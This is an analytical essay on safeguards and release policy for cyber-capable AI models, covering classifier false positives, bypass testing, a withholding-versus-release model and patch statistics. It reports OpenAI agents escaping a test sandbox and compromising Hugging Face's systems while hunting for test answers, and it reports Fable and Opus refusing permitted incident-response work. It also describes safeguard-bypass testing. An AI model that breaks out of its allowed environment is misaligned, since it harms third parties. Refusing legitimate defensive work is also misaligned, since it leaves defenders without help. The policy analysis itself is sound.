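The best-known figure, that fallback occurs in less than 5% of sessions, comes from Anthropic's own early data. It is an average over all users and all the subjects the classifiers cover, which in June included biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. A security engineer may therefore see a fallback every day, even if people who never ask about these subjects may never see one. Anthropic warns Fable users who do routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates.

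Anthropic also ran its hacking tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers on and fallback switched off, and the model made no progress on any of them. But the tests included no attempt to evade the safeguards, so they show only that the classifiers detect undisguised attacks.

One external partner, which Anthropic did not name, sent Fable single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known bypass techniques. Outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

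A thousand hours is roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. That is a respectable test, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency could put in many times as many hours. Anthropic reported at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal bypass in only a brief first period of testing. The institute might have got no further with more time, but this is the most worrying of the results because a skilled team got part of the way quickly.

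Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal bypass of its safeguards. It aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it notices them before anyone uses them at scale, so the classifiers serve partly to give the people who monitor use more time to catch bypasses.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Fable 5 before and after Anthropic changed them in June. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful support because the center has no product to sell, although the public learned of the assessment through Anthropic.

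### Why most blocked users are harmless

If attackers are rare, most of the people that even a very good classifier blocks will be honest. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are malicious, that the classifier catches 99% of those, and that 5% of all sessions end in a fallback. Only 99 of the 50,000 fallbacks would then be malicious sessions. The 5% is the upper limit Anthropic gave, and the other assumptions are invented.

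| Hypothetical sessions | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,901 | 949,999 | 999,900 |
| All | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 50,000 blocked sessions are malicious, or about one in 505. The classifier blocks 99% of attackers and only 5% of everyone else, but the proportion is still low because there are about 10,000 times as many harmless sessions as malicious ones. Even with 1,000 malicious sessions instead of 100, only about one blocked session in 50 would be malicious.

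A block is therefore very weak evidence against the user, and a lab that closed accounts after a single block would mostly punish honest customers. Its staff also could not sensibly investigate all 50,000 sessions to find the 99, so they would need other evidence, such as repeated attempts from one account.

Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to block it. Anthropic intends to block some harmless requests, such as those from a penetration tester with a signed contract, so not all of the 49,901 harmless sessions are errors by its definition. The tester's requests would not be counted in the decrease in false positives that Anthropic reports, however often Fable refused them.

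The 99% catch rate may also overstate the protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If he has a 1% chance of getting through in each session and the sessions are independent, he has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 sessions. Real attempts are not independent, because a method that fails once will often fail again, and Anthropic may close the account long before the hundredth attempt. Judging the risk from a patient attacker therefore also requires knowing how quickly the lab notices him.

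Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sending 49,901 people to a slightly weaker model does little harm compared with missing one attack that could shut down a hospital, but it does more if many of those people are trying to protect hospitals. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of open-weight release, recommends measuring separately how much misuse default safeguards deter and how much friction they add to legitimate work. This is good advice for hosted models too. Anthropic has reported the friction mainly as a share of sessions, or as a change from the previous version, and the deterrence mainly as bypass attempts that failed. An outsider can't calculate a catch rate from hours of failed attempts, and so can't use these figures to judge whether the balance is right.

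### The Hugging Face intrusion

Friction became a practical problem between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment during a hacking test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and had run the test without the classifiers it uses on its products, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

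After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. It wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the log, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

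The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The team finished its analysis in hours and said the work would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Anthropic's July list classes log analysis and incident response as benign use, so by Anthropic's own account Fable should have helped. The likely reason it did not is that a classifier checks everything the model reads, and an intruder's commands look much the same in a victim's log as in an attacker's instructions. Hugging Face had also tried Opus, a weaker model, and that did not solve the problem.

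When Fable 5 came out in June, CSO reported that Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, had found Fable rerouting his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Two reports are too few to show how often this happens, but they describe the same fault, and Lee's was a warning a month before anyone needed the model in an emergency.

The intrusion does not show whether criminals can get past the safeguards on public models, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards itself, inside its own laboratory. Hugging Face did not yet know who the attacker was when it wrote on 16 July that its own work was blocked while the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". It considered two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI's technical report concluded that the safeguards it uses in production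 would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after the event and did not test it.

It is also unclear from this case how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face did not say that the intruder got further because of them, and it had a substitute model running soon enough to finish the analysis in hours. But few victims are as well prepared. Hugging Face's business is sharing AI models, and it had the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice, whereas a hospital might have had to work without one.

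Hugging Face also has an interest in people valuing open models, but its advice was modest. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

### Changes up to Fable 5.2

The first change to Fable's safeguards made the friction worse. The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring the model on 1 July blocked the bypass behind the suspension in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. (This 99% refers to one known technique, so it can't serve as the catch rate in the hypothetical above.)

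Customers complained about these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different models, as saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

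Part of this reduction came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them, and requests that had counted as too risky in August no longer did. Requests for penetration testing and for searching compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier had become at telling attackers from defenders.

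Fable 5.1 was also better at hacking than Fable 5, and Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for that reason. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity bypass. In June it had reported that testers found no universal bypass, which is a different standard, so the two results are hard to compare.

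Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model with different safeguards, so the safeguards probably account for much of the gap, though some of it may be chance. Fable 5, also with its safeguards on, had scored 42.0%, so upgrading to Fable 5.1 raised a customer's score by 13.8 points, far more than the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

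Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks, or about one in six. This estimate is rough because the September figure covers Claude Code, while the November figure also covers Anthropic's chat app and Cowork tool. The September cut may also have been measured from a high level, since Anthropic had made the safeguards stricter in July. In the hypothetical million sessions, cutting all blocks to a sixth without missing any more attackers would raise the malicious share of blocks from one in 505 to about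 one in 84. About 41,700 fewer harmless users would be blocked, though nearly all of those still blocked would be harmless.

These figures all come from Anthropic, and they measure blocks, which a lab can reduce just by letting more requests through. Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its classifiers still had difficulty with cybersecurity requests in the autumn. The company charges for some biology requests blocked before Fable has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. It says it charges for the biology requests because its false positive rates are lowest in biology and two other categories.

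On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic now also considers what it calls account trust signals, as well as the text of a request, to reduce false positives. It may therefore treat two customers differently even if neither has applied to a programme. This could help the hospital's tester, whose requests look like an extortionist's but whose account may not. But if her request is blocked and a colleague's identical one goes through, she could be unable to find out why.

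According to Pogorelec, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can now use the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, without belonging to the Cyber Verification Program, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. A hospital on that plan can have Mythos 5.2 search its booking system's code for flaws, but it still needs Anthropic's approval before its tester can use the model to break into the system.

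## Whether withholding delays attackers more than defenders

The main argument for withholding a model with strong offensive capability is that delay gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the phrase "preparation time" for the months before models that anyone can download catch up with the best closed ones.

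The objection is that withholding delays only people who cannot get a comparable capability another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train its own model on a better model's answers, but a hospital will do none of these things. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". If capable attackers find a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders do, withholding could even give the attackers a head start.

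### Three waiting times

Commey turns this disagreement into a comparison of waiting times. Capable attackers wait until they have an adequate substitute, meaning another model or tool that can do the job, and so do ordinary defenders, whom the lab has not given access. The selected partners have the model from the start, but they protect nobody until they deploy their repairs.

| Yearly rate | What happens at this rate | Assumed value | Average wait |
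|---|---|---|---|
| s | Capable attackers acquire a substitute | 0.95 | 12.6 months |
| d | Ordinary defenders acquire a substitute | 0.70 | 17.1 months |
| m | Selected partners deploy protection | 2.5 | 4.8 months |

The average wait in years is one divided by the rate. Commey assumes the waits are exponential, so a group's chance of success in the next week is the same however long it has already waited. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its overall rate is the sum of their rates. An attacker who can steal weights as well as wait for a rival's model therefore has a higher rate than a defender who can only wait. Commey chose the values in the table as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

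Commey then calculates how much time each group has with the capability while the lab withholds the model, giving later time less weight through a discount rate r of 0.35 a year. A group that has the capability from the start gets a total of 1/r. A group that acquires it at time T gets exp(−rT)/r, and the average over all the possible waits of the capable attackers is s/(s + r) times the full total. With the assumed values, capable attackers keep 0.95/1.30, or 73%, of the access that immediate release would give them, and ordinary defenders keep 0.70/1.05, or 67%.

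The fraction s/(s + r) increases with s, so the group that finds substitutes faster loses less when a lab withholds a model. Withholding therefore gives capable attackers an advantage in access exactly when s is greater than d. Commey calls this result access inversion. It holds at any discount rate, though with these inputs the advantage is only six percentage points.

After one year of withholding, 61% of capable attackers and 50% of ordinary defenders would have found a substitute. Releasing the model at the start would have raised both figures to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. Release can instead add more for attackers if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, or if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, where attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds nearly four times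 as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

Releasing a model may increase total harm even if defenders gain more access than capable attackers do, because release also equips casual attackers who would never have found a substitute, and because nobody can recall published weights. Defenders' larger gain in access therefore doesn't by itself make release the better policy.

### How fast attackers must be before release is better

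Commey compares keeping a model under the lab's control with publishing its weights. The faster capable attackers find substitutes for the model, the less extra harm publication does through them, since they would soon have had the capability anyway. If everything else stays fixed, publication therefore becomes steadily better relative to control as that speed rises, and there is at most one speed at which it becomes the better choice.

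In the simplest version of the calculation, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the crossing point is

s* = r × θ/(1 − θ).

θ is the net loss from publishing if capable attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm that permanent access would let them do. If θ is 0.75, the other effects of publishing offset a quarter of that harm. With r at 0.35, s* is 1.05, so publishing is better if capable attackers would find a substitute in less than about eleven months on average. If θ is 0.9, publishing is better only if they would find one in less than four months on average.

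There may be no crossing point. If casual misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits of publishing, θ is at least 1 and control is better however fast capable attackers are. If publishing would do more good than harm even when capable attackers had no substitute, θ is zero or less and control is never better. So the argument that attackers will get the capability anyway is incomplete without an estimate of publication's other effects.

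"Release" here means publishing a model's weights. Anthropic's alternative to Project Glasswing was to sell the public structured access to Mythos Preview, not to publish its weights. The threshold is therefore more relevant to a company such as Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer that published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July, than to Anthropic.

### The head start from April to June

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. In Commey's model it gives a real head start only if the partners finish deploying protection before capable attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

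P = m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t)),

where t is the length of the window in years. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the partners beat the attackers if the window never closes. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one of them finishes before it does close.

Anthropic released Fable 5 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. With Commey's assumed inputs, the chance of a real head start in a window of that length is about one in three:

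| Length of window | s = 0.95 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| One year | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| No end | 0.72 | 0.56 |

How quickly attackers find a substitute hardly matters for a window this short. Even if they never found one, the partners would have only a 35% chance of finishing their repairs within 63 days, because they need almost five months on average. With the attackers' speed unchanged, doubling the partners' speed to m = 5 would raise the chance from 33% to 54%. On these assumptions, a lab that withholds its model for two months would gain much more by helping its partners make repairs faster than by keeping attackers from using its rivals' models. Commey therefore recommends tying such a window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems.

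The 63-day figure probably understates the head start, because Fable 5's classifiers kept the window at least partly open after June. If the window for exploit development is counted as still open eight months after April, the chance rises to about 0.65. The window would have closed sooner for anyone who found a bypass. The formula also leaves out leaks from the selected partners and how much of the world's software those partners cover.

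### Which policy comes out best

Commey's full calculation compares four policies, and in it harm can rise faster than the gap between attackers and defenders. It also includes benefits such as privacy and competition, and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Commey first ran it with one central set of values, then with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare with central values | Best policy in the main 2,048 combinations | Best policy with wider ranges |
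|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with few restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are the shares of input combinations in which each policy wins, not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. The 43.6% is therefore weak evidence for open weights, since it mostly reflects the choice of inputs. With the central values, the best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

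The changes in these shares are more informative. Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for attackers' relative speed, and rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for casual misuse. Over these ranges, the amount of casual misuse therefore affects the case for control more than the race between capable attackers and defenders does. The assumed benefits of openness also matter a great deal, and Commey calls their ordering across the four policies the most consequential structural assumption.

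None of the four policies exactly matches Anthropic's approach with Fable 5, a hosted model it sold widely behind classifiers. The calculation is more useful for identifying which quantities to measure, and there is at least some evidence on two of them, the speed of attackers and the speed of repair.

### How soon a substitute appears

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weights model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure rests on only a few simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence than the short tasks.

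If open weights were the only route to a substitute, and took four to seven months on average, s would be between about 1.7 and 3, much higher than Commey's 0.95. The chance of a real head start would then fall from 0.70 to between 0.45 and 0.58 in a year-long window, but would still be about 0.3 in a 63-day window.

But the lag may not apply to Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The next test suggested that they had not by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models, and finished the network in one of ten attempts.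 Its average is close to the 16 steps Opus 4.6 reached, which would put it about five months behind on this one test.

The difference in writing exploits was larger. The evaluators gave the models 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and checked how far each model got towards running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 never succeeded in running its code. The best American models, with their safeguards off, succeeded for 20 of the flaws on average. In July, then, an attacker with the best open model may have had a fair substitute for Mythos Preview for attacking a weakly defended network, but had a poor one for attacking a browser.

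A skilled and well-funded attacker could do better than these tests suggest. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called AgentFlow, in which researchers automatically improved the software around an open-weights model. The resulting system found ten zero-days in a widely used browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox. The search ran for seven days on 192 graphics processors. A state agency can afford that and a hospital can't, so this result supports the objection to withholding better than the average lag does.

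The lag alone doesn't support the objection, because defenders can download an open model on the same day as attackers. A new open model therefore raises both s and d. Commey's calculation leaves out such shared events because it treats the two groups' waits as independent, a limitation Commey acknowledges. Access inversion follows only if attackers have other routes or can make better use of what they download. Hardware is one likely reason for a difference, since Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and a hospital is likely to have far fewer.

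### How quickly defenders repaired what they found

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software. The counts by Anthropic (2026) for 2 November are:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
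| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Findings for which maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The rows do not form a single sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside review. Maintainers had received only 1,862 through the reviewing firms. Some of the other confirmed findings were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet reported many real flaws because it lacked the capacity. The defender-first window was already running for those flaws, but the people who could patch them did not know they existed.

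VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counts far fewer repairs than Anthropic, which counts a patch for 629 flaws. VulnCheck uses the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as received by maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two sources and concluded that the 217 are among the 629.

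These figures differ in trend as well as in total. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that at the beginning of September the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and the dashboard 421 patched ones. By November, VulnCheck's figure had risen by 15 and Anthropic's by 208. VulnCheck's claim that repairs had stalled depends on the ledger's status column, and the dashboard does not support it. But both sources show that discovery is far ahead of repair. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws they had received, and by VulnCheck's, 4%.

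Those percentages are more useful than the share of all 37,966 candidates, since maintainers can't be expected to patch flaws that Anthropic has not reported. The percentages may still improve, because the total number of flaws reported to maintainers more than doubled between September and November, and maintainers had little time to patch many of the recent ones. Anthropic does not count how many machines have the patches installed.

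The number of ledger entries that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise is not evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) nevertheless takes it as a sign that others find and fix flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Garrity found better evidence of this in September, when he identified 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Such rediscoveries help show how fast attackers could find the same flaws.

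Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time before the company publishes the details of a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The 30-day limit takes effect in 2027. Anthropic is making the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are getting faster, because secrecy then protects users for less time, but they are risky if maintainers can't keep up. At Commey's assumed speed of deployment, defenders would have finished 46% of repairs after 90 days but only 19% after 30, though a deadline may make people work faster.

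Many maintainers are already short of time, and some of the reports they receive are poor. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November, according to Poireault. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of an "avalanche" of them (quoted in KIberblick).

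Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that reproduces each flaw before telling the maintainer, and it says developers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Its fifteen projects are too few to compare fairly with Anthropic's 680, and KIberblick has an interest in presenting its method favourably. Still, the result suggests that repair depends partly on the quality of reports, which a lab can improve, and not only on the number of volunteers.

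The public counts leave out what may be the largest benefit, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software without listing each flaw in Anthropic's ledger. In its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that a Palo Alto Networks release had included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose these examples, but a company with paid engineers and control of its own code may well work much faster than a volunteer. A single average value of m for both would then be misleading, because the head start may have helped a big supplier's customers but done almost nothing for users of a neglected open-source program.

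How much the unrepaired flaws matter depends on whether attackers use them. VulnCheck has tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited two of them (0.45%) by 9 November. VulnCheck treats this as a reason to doubt that the discoveries were dangerous. It could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, or that nobody has noticed the attacks. The figure covers only flaws that somebody reported to a developer, so it can't show what attackers would have found if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

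### Casual attackers

Defenders of withholding have a good reply to the objection about capable attackers, which is that withholding delays less capable attackers more than anyone else. A person with little money or skill can't steal a model's weights or run 192 graphics processors for a week. In Commey's terms, such a person's rate of finding a substitute is close to zero, so almost all the capability they get from a release is new to them.

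The Kimi K3 results support this reply for the summer of 2026. The best open model could not turn any of the 41 browser flaws into a full exploit, so an unskilled attacker who relied on it probably could not either. The leading American models could have helped with about half of the flaws if their makers had sold the models without safeguards.

Casual attackers do eventually get substitutes, however, and those are cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weights model. DeepSeek's model did worse on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model. But on short tasks that DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Safeguards also did little to stop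 the Chinese models. DeepSeek's occasionally refused, and AISI got past this by asking again.

Low prices matter because, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, a criminal who can attack thousands of targets doesn't need to succeed often. If a successful break-in is worth $10,000, an attacker who pays $85 per attempt breaks even with one success in about 118 attempts, and one who pays $1.19 needs only one in about 8,400. This leaves out the cost of labour and finding targets, but it suggests that attackers can still profit from using a model well behind the best against badly protected systems. Withholding the best model does little to protect those systems.

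For harder targets, delaying casual attackers has some value, but a lab can do so without withholding the whole model. Classifiers on a hosted model also stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them. In Commey's central case, even safeguards that capable attackers can remove raise the welfare from publishing weights from −1.955 to −1.112, largely because they deter casual misuse. Casual attackers are therefore a strong reason not to release such a model without safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold it once the safeguards work. According to Commey, the number of people who would attack only if a capable model were freely available has not been measured.

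## Whether a capability-based rule can be applied consistently

A lab that withholds a model because of its offensive capability implies that it would also withhold any other model with the same capability. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could each defend their own release decisions, but they did not follow a common rule. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, which scored about as well in the AI Security Institute's first comparison. Mythos Preview did better in later tests, but both companies had made their decisions before those results were available.

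### What equal treatment would require

Consistency means treating like cases alike, and the difficulty is deciding which differences matter. The decision about releasing a model should not depend on which company built it, whether that company is short of computing power, or whether it wants to catch up with a rival. A model that was too dangerous to sell in April should still be too dangerous in June unless something relevant has changed. Anthropic could cite such a change when it sold Fable 5, because by then it had classifiers that it trusted to block attacks.

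Forms of access are harder to compare. The public, a vetted partner and the lab's own staff may all use the same model, and some companies let anyone download the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that access narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its domain of use, and its purpose and demonstrated safety, then place it in the highest of three tiers that any of these ratings indicates. An agent that works for long periods with authority over outside systems could therefore be in the top tier even if its test scores are only moderate.

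A consistent lab would also take equal dangers equally seriously, whatever their kind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for hacking, and for harmful manipulation. Separate levels make sense because 80% on a hacking test doesn't represent the same danger as 80% on a biology test. But someone still has to judge whether the levels are equally strict, which requires estimating the harm each would allow. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the danger of hacking, for which its policy had no threshold.

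When a lab applies its rule consistently, customers and rivals can predict what it will do. Outsiders also have a better chance of noticing when a company cites safety for a decision it made for commercial reasons. Consistency has limited value, though, because a lab that released every model would also be consistent.

A lab could adopt any of four fairly simple rules. It could withhold a model that scores above a fixed level, one that adds a lot to what the public already has, or one that is too capable even with its safeguards on. Or it could withhold a model until defenders have reached named milestones.

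### A fixed score

A rule based on a fixed score is the easiest of these to state and check. Suppose the labs had agreed in April to withhold any model that could finish "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated company network, at least once in ten attempts. The rule would have covered both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and so treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

By July the rule would also have covered Kimi K3, which finished the network once in ten attempts and whose weights anyone can download. As capability rises, a fixed score eventually covers every new leading model, and later the cheap ones too. Labs that obeyed the rule would have nothing new to sell, while the public could download a model that was too dangerous to release under the rule. The labs would then presumably raise the score to keep up with the models available, which would make the rule relative.

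A fixed score has some merit as a limit. A model that can break into a hospital's computer systems doesn't become harmless because five others can do it too, and the limit might work if every developer in the world respected it. But even then the right score would change, because a level of skill that is dangerous this year may be much less dangerous once hospitals have better defences.

A rule could instead limit training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Toh and Jain point out that the relationship between compute and capability changes as training methods become more efficient. A fixed limit would therefore let through increasingly capable models, and Toh and Jain would use compute only to set a minimum level of restriction.

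Chance also produces unequal treatment when tests are small. Suppose the limit is five successes in ten attempts, and two labs have identical models that succeed half the time. Each model has a 62% chance of reaching the limit, so there is a 47% chance that one lab must withhold its model while the other may sell its own. More attempts make unequal treatment less likely only when the models' true success rate is above or below the limit, rather than exactly at it. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would stay below a limit of one half in about 17% of tests with ten attempts, but in only about 2% of tests with a hundred.

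### A limit on the gain over public models

Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already get one as good. This is the argument for a relative rule, under which a lab withholds a model only if it is better than the best public one by more than a set margin.

Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to bypasses in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates them from 0 to 4. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, a bypass scores 0 if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. The comparison must use an equivalent harness, the software around a model (tools, memory, instructions, checks) that turns it into a working agent.

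Under a relative rule, one lab's release can make another's permissible. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. Suppose that these figures also measured each model's lead over the models already on sale, and that the rule allowed a lead of up to five months. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5. That would raise the publicly available level by three months, leaving Mythos Preview only four months ahead, so Anthropic could sell it too without building a classifier or fixing any flaws. Together, the two permitted releases would give the public the seven-month advance that the rule would have forbidden in one release.

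A relative rule limits how much each release can raise the level of publicly available capability, but not how far that level can rise over many releases. The least cautious developer has the most influence over what the rule permits. If one company publishes the weights of a strong model, that level rises permanently, and every other lab is then allowed to release something a little stronger.

A lab's willingness to withhold a model can depend on what its rivals do, even without a written rule. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an essay of 30 November that the company would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it. That position is understandable, but it means that Anthropic could release or withhold the same model depending on what OpenAI or Google had done that month.

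The comparison must also specify a capability. In Commey's model, a substitute is adequate only for a particular task, so one AI model may replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. In July, Kimi K3 was a fair substitute for Mythos Preview against a weakly defended network but not against a browser. A relative rule based on an average of many tests could hide a gap in the capability that matters.

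A restricted model can be only a small improvement on an ordinary one. Google restricted 3.5 Flash Cyber in July. In a test on Chrome's V8 engine, it found 55 confirmed flaws and the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, according to Quartz (2026). That is a gain of 17%, although ten of the flaws had not been found by any other model. If a rule required labs to withhold a model for a gain of 17%, they would have to withhold most new models.

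Google DeepMind gave the technology's dual-use nature as the reason for the restriction, but that reason applies almost as well to a model that found 47 flaws as to one that found 55. A better defence is that few people outside security need a specialised model, so the public lost little when it was withheld. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and the public lost much more when it was withheld. It seems reasonable to take that loss into account, but then one model could be released and another withheld even though they are equally capable.

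### A limit on capability after safeguards

The labs' releases since June best fit a third rule, under which a lab withholds a model only if it is still too dangerous with its safeguards on. Anthropic sold Fable 5 with classifiers, and OpenAI sold Astra with added protections despite its Critical rating. Google seems to have reasoned similarly about Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model.

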